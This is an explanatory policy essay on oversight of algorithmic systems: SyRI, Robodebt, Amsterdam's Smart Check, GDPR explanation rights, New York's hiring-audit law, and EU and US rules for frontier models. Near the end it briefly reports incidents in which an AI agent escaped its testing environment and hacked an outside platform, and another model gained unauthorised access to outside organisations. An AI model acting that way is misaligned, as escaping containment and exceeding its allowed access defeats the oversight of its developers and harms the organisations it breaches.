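Courts, public inquiries and city councils have the time and legal powers that those clinicians lacked. Over the past decade, several have judged systems that governments use to look for welfare fraud or overpayments. The Dutch state kept the workings of its SyRI system secret even from the judges ruling on it. Australian officials started the debt scheme known as Robodebt despite having received legal advice against it. Amsterdam spent years documenting, testing and discussing its Smart Check tool, then abandoned it.

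### What the Dutch state withheld from the judges

SyRI (Systeem Risicoindicatie, roughly "risk indication system") combined records from public bodies to identify people worth investigating for benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. A municipality and the tax authority, for example, could jointly ask the social affairs minister to run it on a neighbourhood. The law let SyRI use 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing and property records. The Hague District Court (2020) found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that SyRI could not use.

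The state gave the court only an outline of the method. A risk model awarded points for each warning sign, with more points for less probable signs. One sign might be that two people claimed benefits at separate addresses but lived together. Anyone whose total reached a cut-off became a potential hit. Analysts at the labour inspectorate removed the cases they considered false alarms, and the minister sent the agencies a risk report on each remaining person.

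The fairness of such a system depends on which signs it counts, how many points each one gets and where the cut-off lies. The state disclosed none of this, nor did it disclose which data each project used or how the inspectorate had validated the models. Nobody had to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or that a risk report named them, although a report could stay on file for two years. They could only watch the Government Gazette for a notice that a project was starting, and later ask whether they were in the register of risk reports.

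The state justified the secrecy by saying that people would adjust their behaviour. This worry has some basis, since officials in an earlier Dutch project checked benefit claimants' living arrangements against their water consumption, and a claimant who knew that could have left a tap running. But Edwards and Veale (2017) argue in *Slave to the Algorithm?* that people often overstate this risk. If only secrecy prevents abuse of a system, they say, people with money and influence have probably worked out its logic already. The risk also doesn't justify withholding the model from a judge, who could in principle examine it in private.

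Several civil society groups sued the state, and a trade union federation joined them. They relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and requires a fair balance between a state's aims and its intrusion. The court agreed with the state that fraud was a serious problem, citing the state's figures of €153 million in social security fraud and at least €500 million in welfare fraud. It also accepted that linking files could be a legitimate response, but it doubted the safeguards.

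The state told the judges that SyRI used a simple decision tree to compare existing facts and did not learn by itself. The judges said they couldn't assess this, because the state had given them nothing they could check. A person named in a risk report could hardly defend herself, since she didn't know what had counted against her. It was also impossible to tell whether SyRI discriminated. The authorities had used it only in so-called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that it would connect fraud with poverty or an immigrant background. The analysts' check for false alarms did not reassure the judges, because nobody outside knew how the analysts made their final selection.

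On 5 February 2020 the court held that the law breached Article 8 and had no binding effect. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants.

The SyRI case is the strongest evidence that oversight can depend on documentation. The judges had legal authority, lawyers on both sides and almost two years, but they still couldn't determine whether SyRI was accurate or biased. They concluded that nobody could rule out discrimination, but did not find that it had occurred.

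The court stopped SyRI even without the documents, because the state has to justify intruding on private life and can lose if it won't produce its evidence. An overseer without documents can therefore still reject a system if the burden of proof is on those defending it, but she can't tell a useful fraud detector from a harmful one. The claimants said that SyRI's projects had achieved nothing, and the court couldn't find out whether the system was the reason.

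The ruling also does not require full public disclosure. The court objected that the law gave no insight into the risk model and no other safeguards to compensate for the secrecy, and it criticised the lack of an independent review before each project. But it refused to order the state to give the claimants the risk models. A law that kept the models from the public but let an independent body inspect them might have survived.

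### Robodebt and the advice that officials ignored

Australia's Department of Human Services began the Robodebt scheme in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments going back to 2010–11. The scheme did not use machine learning. It relied heavily on income averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023.

Australia calculates benefits by the fortnight, but the tax office's income figures cover a whole year. Averaging divides the annual figure by 26, as if everybody earned the same amount every fortnight. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost her job. For the next 13 fortnights she truthfully reported no income and received a benefit of $500 each time. For simplicity, this example assumes that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $100.

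| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Fortnightly income while on benefit | $0 | $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | 50% × $900 = $450 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | $0 | 13 × $450 = $5,850 |

She owes nothing, but the formula produces a debt of $5,850. Averaging is roughly right for someone with a steady part-time wage, but it can be badly wrong for people whose work has stopped or comes and goes, which is often why they claim benefits. To disprove a debt from 2010, a person had to show what she had earned each fortnight, and she might have thrown away the payslips long ago.

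Anyone could have found this flaw with simple arithmetic, and government lawyers found a legal one before the scheme began. *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an article in the law society journal LSJ, reconstructs the sequence from the commission's report. In June 2014 an internal minute at Human Services set out the plan and did not identify the law as an obstacle. The Department of Social Services took its own legal advice, and in November 2014 its lawyers replied that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time.

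InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reports that Mark Gladman, a senior lawyer at Human Services, told the inquiry that he too had raised concerns in 2017. Several oversight agencies looked into the scheme, and an appeals tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases, but Community Legal Centres Australia points out that the scheme stayed in place until 2019. A tribunal win cleared only the debt of the person who appealed, and the department kept using the formula on everyone else.

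In the report's preface, which the Tasmanian Times (2023) reprinted, Holmes describes "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the scheme's lack of a legal basis from coming to light. She also criticised the offices of the Information Commissioner and the Ombudsman, two of the bodies meant to oversee Australia's government. The scheme ended after a challenge in the Federal Court. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero, according to a briefing by APRA (2024), the country's financial regulator.

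The November 2014 legal advice was correct and came from people qualified to give it, but no limit on the scheme followed. Publishing the advice might have changed a great deal, because members of parliament and welfare lawyers could have read it before the first debt notice went out. Tribunal members already knew how the formula worked, so publishing that would have changed little. A model card could describe averaging perfectly and report how often it was wrong without including a section on whether the law allows it.

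Robodebt was partly a failure of transparency, but one that technical documentation would not have fixed. The Australian Government has accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle, and has acknowledged that existing checks and balances should have stopped the scheme long before a court did.

### Amsterdam's careful experiment

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year the Dutch childcare benefits scandal became public. The national government had used a risk-profiling algorithm in a crackdown that wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, and it resigned over the scandal in 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a copy of an MIT Technology Review story, describes how the city tried to do better.

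When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records and sometimes visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over this decision, sending fewer people to investigators while finding a larger share of applications with errors.

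Amsterdam chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model designed so that people can follow how it reaches a score. It was trained on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before. It left out gender, nationality and age. Anyone who scored above 0.56 was referred to investigators, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative group Lighthouse Reports.

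The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved Smart Check. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, called for an end to it, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed age and some other variables but continued the project.

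It also had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version of the model show why that was difficult:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom the model flagged | 26% | 44% |

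By most of these measures the model was harder on foreign applicants, but a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, reducing one gap tends to widen another. The city decided to equalise the figures in the second row, reasoning that needless investigations do harm and that every group should bear the same share of them.

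The city had tested this version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city also checked its own caseworkers, which governments rarely do, and found that they tended to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had merited investigation, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. The gap between the two groups nearly vanished, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

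In 2023 the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications over several months. By the journalists' account, it flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and its flags were right about as often as theirs. The model was now biased in the opposite direction. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than foreigners.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance that a case needed investigation when half of all cases did. The same score would mean a chance of about 9% when only 7% did. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but the low cut-off doesn't explain why the bias reversed.

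Chance might explain part of the gap. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men, it would have wrongly flagged about 98 women, or 22% more. A model that treated both sexes alike would produce a gap that large about one time in six. This may be why the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, calls the bias analysis inconclusive. The platform also says that the model appeared to outperform the old method and raise fewer false alarms, which contradicts the journalists. The two journalistic accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. These disagreements make it surprisingly hard to establish what the pilot found, although the project was well documented.

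In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot because he could not be certain that the model didn't discriminate. The project's manager had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city council backed Groot Wassink the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The records made this decision easier to reach. The city had chosen its measure of fairness before the pilot and had already applied it to the first model and to its caseworkers, so the team could not easily explain away a bad result. The records also let outsiders check the model. Amsterdam gave the journalists its documents and code as soon as they asked. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing data on individuals, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. These showed that the model was more likely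 to wrongly flag applicants with children, a disparity the city had not examined. The exercise also exposed gaps in the city's records, as staff could not reproduce the original split between training and test data.

Documents from before the pilot described the model as fair and 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and these results persuaded the team to continue. Testing on live applications then showed that the model was biased. The Participation Council had opposed the project 20 months earlier without any pilot results, and Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, urged the city to stop because it hadn't shown that it needed the algorithm. Politics was also a factor, since Groot Wassink told the council that he would have struggled to defend a biased model against critics.

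Stopping also had a drawback, because applicants went back to caseworkers whom the city's own tests had found to be biased. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. A documented algorithm is easier to criticise than an undocumented habit, so a less conscientious city might decide it is safer not to measure anything.

### What a person can demand to know

A woman whose application the model flagged could not learn why from totals for 1,600 applications. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The EU's Court of Justice explained that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025).

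A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract for €10 a month because an automated check by the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but the information it sent her showed a very good credit standing. A court in Vienna saw clear signs that this information was false, and asked the Court of Justice what information she could demand.

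The judges held that she has a right to an explanation she can understand of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. A useful explanation might be that her score fell below the limit because she had moved house twice in a year. If she had in fact moved only once, she would know what to dispute.

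A short explanation is also easy to get wrong or invent. The Vienna court's expert therefore wanted the firm to disclose the formula, the value it gave to each fact about the customer, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that the customer could check whether the firm had treated her consistently. Disclosing all this might have revealed trade secrets and other people's data. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025), a law firm's briefing, explains that under the Court's ruling, a company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the claim against the person's right to know.

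It is sensible to give the customer an explanation she can use and to let someone with the power to appoint an expert compare it with the real calculation. The judges in The Hague could not compare the state's description of SyRI with the model.

The ruling would not necessarily help people in the Dutch cases, because it concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Analysts reviewed SyRI's hits, and the Hague court left open whether SyRI's risk reports counted as such decisions. In Amsterdam, an employee made the final decision on each application. Article 86 of the AI Act may cover some partly automated decisions once the rules on high-risk systems apply.

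### Knowledge without power

The Austrian customer won her first judgment in October 2019, more than five years before the Court of Justice ruled. Few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long. Edwards and Veale warn of a "transparency fallacy", the belief that rights to an explanation will put individuals in control of algorithms. They compare it to online privacy policies, which almost everybody accepts without reading. They argue that most people lack the time, money and expertise to use an explanation, and that the explanation may not be good enough to help even those who have all three.

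*Slave to the Algorithm?* summarises a broader argument by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, two scholars of technology and society, that transparency puts the burden on individuals to find information, interpret it and decide whether it matters. They may then discover that they can't change anything. Attention to the software may also distract from the institutions and power relations behind it.

Robodebt fits this argument best. People who understood income averaging could win at the tribunal, but they couldn't stop the department from using it on others. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council received an unusually detailed presentation of the model, its data and its bias tests. But it had no veto, so the city could change a few variables and start the pilot.

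Yet in every case information mattered once it reached someone with the power to act on it. The Federal Court could end Robodebt, and Groot Wassink could end Smart Check. One customer in Vienna obtained a ruling that applies across the EU, so an individual right can protect many people who never use it. The SyRI case supports Edwards and Veale in one respect, because organisations won it and the court declared inadmissible the claims of the two private individuals who had joined them.

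The critics are therefore right about individuals acting alone, but their argument is weaker against disclosure to courts, journalists and pressure groups. Edwards and Veale seem to agree. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they call for more attention to impact assessments, judicial review, collections of models that others can examine, and agencies that act on users' behalf.

### Public registers of algorithms

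A public register can help such groups find systems worth examining. The Dutch government runs one in which public bodies describe their algorithms' purpose and data, the role of staff, and any impact assessments. Residents can learn from the entry for Amsterdam's *Discharge advice tool* that an algorithm has helped select requests for relief from municipal taxes since July 2025, and that an employee makes the final decision. People could not find out this much about the data and methods SyRI used.

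But a reader of the register can't tell which systems are missing from it, and the entries can be incomplete or out of date. The entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, was edited as recently as September 2025 and correctly lists the algorithm as out of use, but its start date field is empty. It still states that the model treats groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it judges applications better than staff do. It does not give the results of the pilot or the reason the city stopped it.

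## New York City's disclosure law for hiring software

New York City makes private employers disclose their use of some hiring software, but as with the Dutch register, outsiders can't tell which uses go undisclosed. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use certain automated tools to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion only if an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates in the city that it uses the tools. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law a first in the nation.

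Most employers lease their hiring tools from vendors, but the law places the duties on employers because the city can't regulate software companies based elsewhere. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Candidates can ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it, for example because the candidate has a disability.

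The law also sets no pass mark for the audit. An employer whose tool does badly can publish the result and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply. The idea was that applicants would avoid employers with biased tools, and that publicity and the risk of a discrimination case would push employers towards fairer tools.

### The impact ratio

The central figure in each audit is the impact ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) tells auditors to calculate the selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divide it by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose a tool screens 200 applicants:

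| | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 120 | 60 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 80 | 28 | 35% | 0.70 |

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. If the tool had advanced four more women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80.

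The ratio doesn't show whether the tool chooses good candidates or how often it rejects qualified people. A lottery would score close to 1 for large groups and be useless for hiring. The warehouse hiring tool's problem with career breaks might not appear in a New York audit, because the law covers only sex, race and ethnicity. The law also leaves out age and disability.

For tools that give scores, auditors count how many people in each group score above the median, but employers rarely use the median as their cut-off. If 200 men and 200 women apply, and 104 men and 96 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 0.92. If the employer then interviews only the top 40, and these are 25 men and 15 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.60, but the published figure would still be 0.92, even though it was calculated correctly.

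In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 83% of them, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, which can greatly change the ratio. Suppose the first tool had advanced 36 of the 80 women, giving a ratio of 0.90. If another 40 applicants had not stated their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the selection rate for women would be 36 out of 120, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.60.

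Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that reported how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They concede that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%.

Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids ratios based on a handful of people, but it mostly removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

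Auditors may pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so an audit may include little or no data from the employer that publishes it. If there are too few real records, auditors may use test data, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

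### The employer decides whether the law applies

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by a person.

The law can apply to one employer and not another, even if both use the same CV-scoring software. It applies to an employer that bases 50% of its decision on the score, 30% on experience and 20% on references, because the score counts more than any other factor. It doesn't apply to one that bases 40% on the score and 45% on experience, as long as that employer never uses the score to overrule a recruiter. An applicant can't see these weights, and recruiters may not follow them. If a recruiter reads only the applications with the highest scores,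 the score in effect determines who gets considered, whatever its official weight.

Each employer makes this judgement for itself, and the law offers no formal way to challenge it. A New York employer can publish nothing and, unlike a provider that claims an exemption under the EU AI Act, doesn't have to record its reasons or register the tool.

### 18 audit reports from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested which disclosures an applicant could find. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After the researchers checked the results and asked employers for corrections, the total was 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

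Of these employers, 267 had openings in the city at the time, and the researchers found 14 audit reports and 12 notices among them. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weaker evidence about restaurants and warehouses. The students also didn't apply for any jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

It is tempting to conclude that about 95% of employers broke the law, but the researchers list seven possible reasons for finding nothing, and some of them are lawful:

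| Possible reason | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It sends the notice by email or post | Not as far as the notice is concerned |
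| It published the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the audit summary must be conspicuous |

Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An outsider can count the employers that have visibly complied but can't tell how many have broken the law, because nobody knows how many employers it covers. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and an outsider can't check whether they are right.

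Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. A published ratio of 0.70 gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which can cost an employer much more than the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer in the pilot study had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

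Selective publication could explain why only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But it can't be the full explanation, because some employers and vendors do publish unfavourable results. In the larger collection that Gerchick and colleagues studied, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because an audit that breaks results down by race and sex together contains many ratios.

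Applicants could do little with the reports. The students often clicked through more than 15 pages without finding one, and Wright and colleagues thought none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. An applicant who sees a ratio of 0.75 also doesn't know whether the employer's human recruiters would be fairer, because no law requires employers to measure that. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary by one of the study's partners, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the documents.

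### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective".

The state's auditors interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and made test calls to 311, the city's complaint hotline. The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but it received very few and had not looked into why. Of the test calls about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

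The auditors also rechecked the department's review of 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, whereas the department had found one problem. The potential violations concerned the quality and independence of the audits, the data and methods, and whether the companies had published the results properly. DLA Piper adds that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had relevant expertise.

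The 17 are potential violations and have not all been investigated, so they don't prove that the department missed 16 breaches. But both groups reviewed the same companies, and such a large difference suggests the department's review was superficial. The department had documents to check and experts it could have asked.

The department had found the 32 companies through work by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. All of them had published audits, so the comparison does not cover employers that published none. The Comptroller's staff looked for such employers in federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints, which the department had not done routinely.

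### The city's response and what changed in 2026

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak because the department seldom receives complaints, so it would see little evidence either way. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to handle complaints better, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and sometimes ask for demonstrations of the tools.

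The department declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, and sources disagree about whether the law would allow one. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, whereas Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report the Comptroller's view that the law allows proactive enforcement.

In early 2026, the department gained a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes his strategy as enforcing existing laws and strengthening the city's ability to challenge technology companies. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor has expanded the department's budget and staff, and that the department has a new research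 and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. The study could show how many employers use such tools, but it doesn't require employers that have published no audit to explain why.

Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned discriminatory uses, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Local Law 144 has no such limit on what employers may do.

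### What the law achieved and how to repair it

Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software, so the city had no model to copy. Wright and colleagues criticise it severely but think it may still do some good by making employers pause, measure their results and ask whether they need the tools. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. The law also gave researchers 116 audits to study, many of which would probably not exist without it.

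It is harder to show that hiring became fairer. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 updates for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of the updates appeared to use data from the same period as before. If employers stopped using their tools, the decisions went back to recruiters, who may be no fairer than the tools.

The law's first failure was in getting employers to produce audits, because outsiders can't tell which ones are missing. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and having the agency publish all the audits in one place. Applicants would then not have to search for audits, and employers couldn't silently replace an old audit with a new one. But null compliance would continue, since an employer that thinks the law doesn't apply would still register nothing.

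The city could close that gap by requiring employers to register every tool that scores or ranks applicants and to explain any claim that the law doesn't apply. Each entry could include the tool's name, how much weight its output carries and the name of the manager who made the judgement. A false entry would be a breach, which the department could prove by comparing the entry with what recruiters do. Small employers would face some extra paperwork, but much less than an audit requires. Wright and colleagues suggest a simpler rule, under which the law would cover any tool that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. That rule would leave less room for dispute but require audits of tools that barely affect decisions.

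Testing the documents' claims also failed, because the impact ratio may not reflect the cut-off an employer actually uses and because the department checked the audits poorly. Auditors could report the ratio at that cut-off, with a range that allows for missing data.

The law also doesn't limit the use of a tool after an audit, however bad the result. The city could require an employer whose ratio falls below 0.8 to investigate the cause and either correct the tool or justify it. A fixed minimum would be easier to enforce, but it would give employers another reason to claim that the law doesn't cover them and give auditors a reason to choose favourable data. Legal protection for employers that publish bad results would encourage honesty, but it could deprive rejected applicants of the evidence they need to sue.

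## Documents about the most capable AI models

The most capable AI models, often called frontier models, have no single purpose. One model can draft a letter, answer a question about a drug dose, write software or work as an agent, carrying out a long task on a computer with little supervision. This makes frontier models harder to document than tools with one known use, such as a New York hiring tool or a sepsis alert, so regulators in Europe and the United States ask for documents that concentrate on the worst harm a model could cause.

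A general-purpose model's error rate depends on what people use it for, so its developer can't report a single figure. Suppose a model answers 95% of tax questions correctly but only 70% of questions about drug doses. It is right 92.5% of the time if nine in ten questions are about tax and the rest are about drug doses, but only 82.5% of the time if the questions are split evenly. The developer can forbid some uses, but it can't test every use it allows.

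Versions also change quickly. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra on the market in September 2026, planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Research as slow as the Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model would describe a version that most people had stopped using. A developer can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it by giving it new standing instructions or connecting it to new tools.

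Some abilities come to light only after release. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) raised an existing OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7% by adding the words "Let's think step by step", without retraining the model. An honest test report from a month earlier could therefore have greatly understated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a single round of tests as a minimum because users may later get more out of the model.

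### What the EU requires

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are separate from those for high-risk systems, and the 2026 amendment did not postpone the general-purpose duties. They have applied to new models since August 2025. Providers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), a law firm's briefing.

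Providers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code written by independent experts. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must prove in another way that they meet them.

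*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) contains three transparency measures, which require signatories to document each model, share the information with those entitled to it, and protect the quality and security of that information. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* shows who should receive each item. For example, a company that builds a hiring tool on the model should automatically get the items meant for it, such as the kinds of input the model accepts and the type and origin of its training data. Figures on computing power and energy use are only for authorities.

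The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the form only if it asks for it. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request and ask only for what is strictly necessary. A form could therefore be incomplete for years before an official notices.

The Act adds further duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm on a large scale. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is:

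training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the limit. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the limit. The provider does this calculation itself and notifies the Commission. Outsiders can't check the calculation unless they know the number of parameters and tokens.

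Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a provider of such a model writes a general framework for assessing risk and a safety and security model report for each model. The report normally has to reach the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale. The provider describes its tests and safeguards in the report and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also state when that explanation would no longer hold, for example if somebody found a reliable way around the filter that blocks questions about weapons. The provider publishes a summary at most, and only where doing so helps people assess or reduce the risk.

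### What the American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish its safety framework. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks and how far outsiders were involved in it. It can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must explain the omissions and keep the full text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

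New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit could establish whether a company did what it said it would do in its published framework.

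| Document | Who writes it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation form | Signatories of the EU Code | Partly companies that build on the model; authorities on request |
| Summary of training data | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Public |
| Safety and security model report | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
| Safety framework | The same signatories; large developers in California and New York | AI Office in the EU; public in the two states |
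| Report on each new model | Frontier developers in California | Public, with some parts removed |
| Summary of risks from the company's own use of its models | Large frontier developers in California | The state's Office of Emergency Services |

The EU gives more detail to the AI Office, a regulator with technical staff, while California lets journalists, researchers and competitors read what a company has promised. Public access allows a university team to notice a problem that the AI Office may overlook, while reporting to a regulator can cover information that no company will publish, such as a full account of how somebody might steal its model.

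Penalties also differ. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York. In the EU, fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, the same percentage as for high-risk systems. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues". If those fail, it can demand documents, order access to a model and require safeguards. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that the Office could recall a model in extreme cases.

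It soon had reason to use these powers. That summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August as the date of the first formal requests. His firm represents providers, and he describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters what the requests covered. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models:

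- how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing the model
- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor use of the model after release

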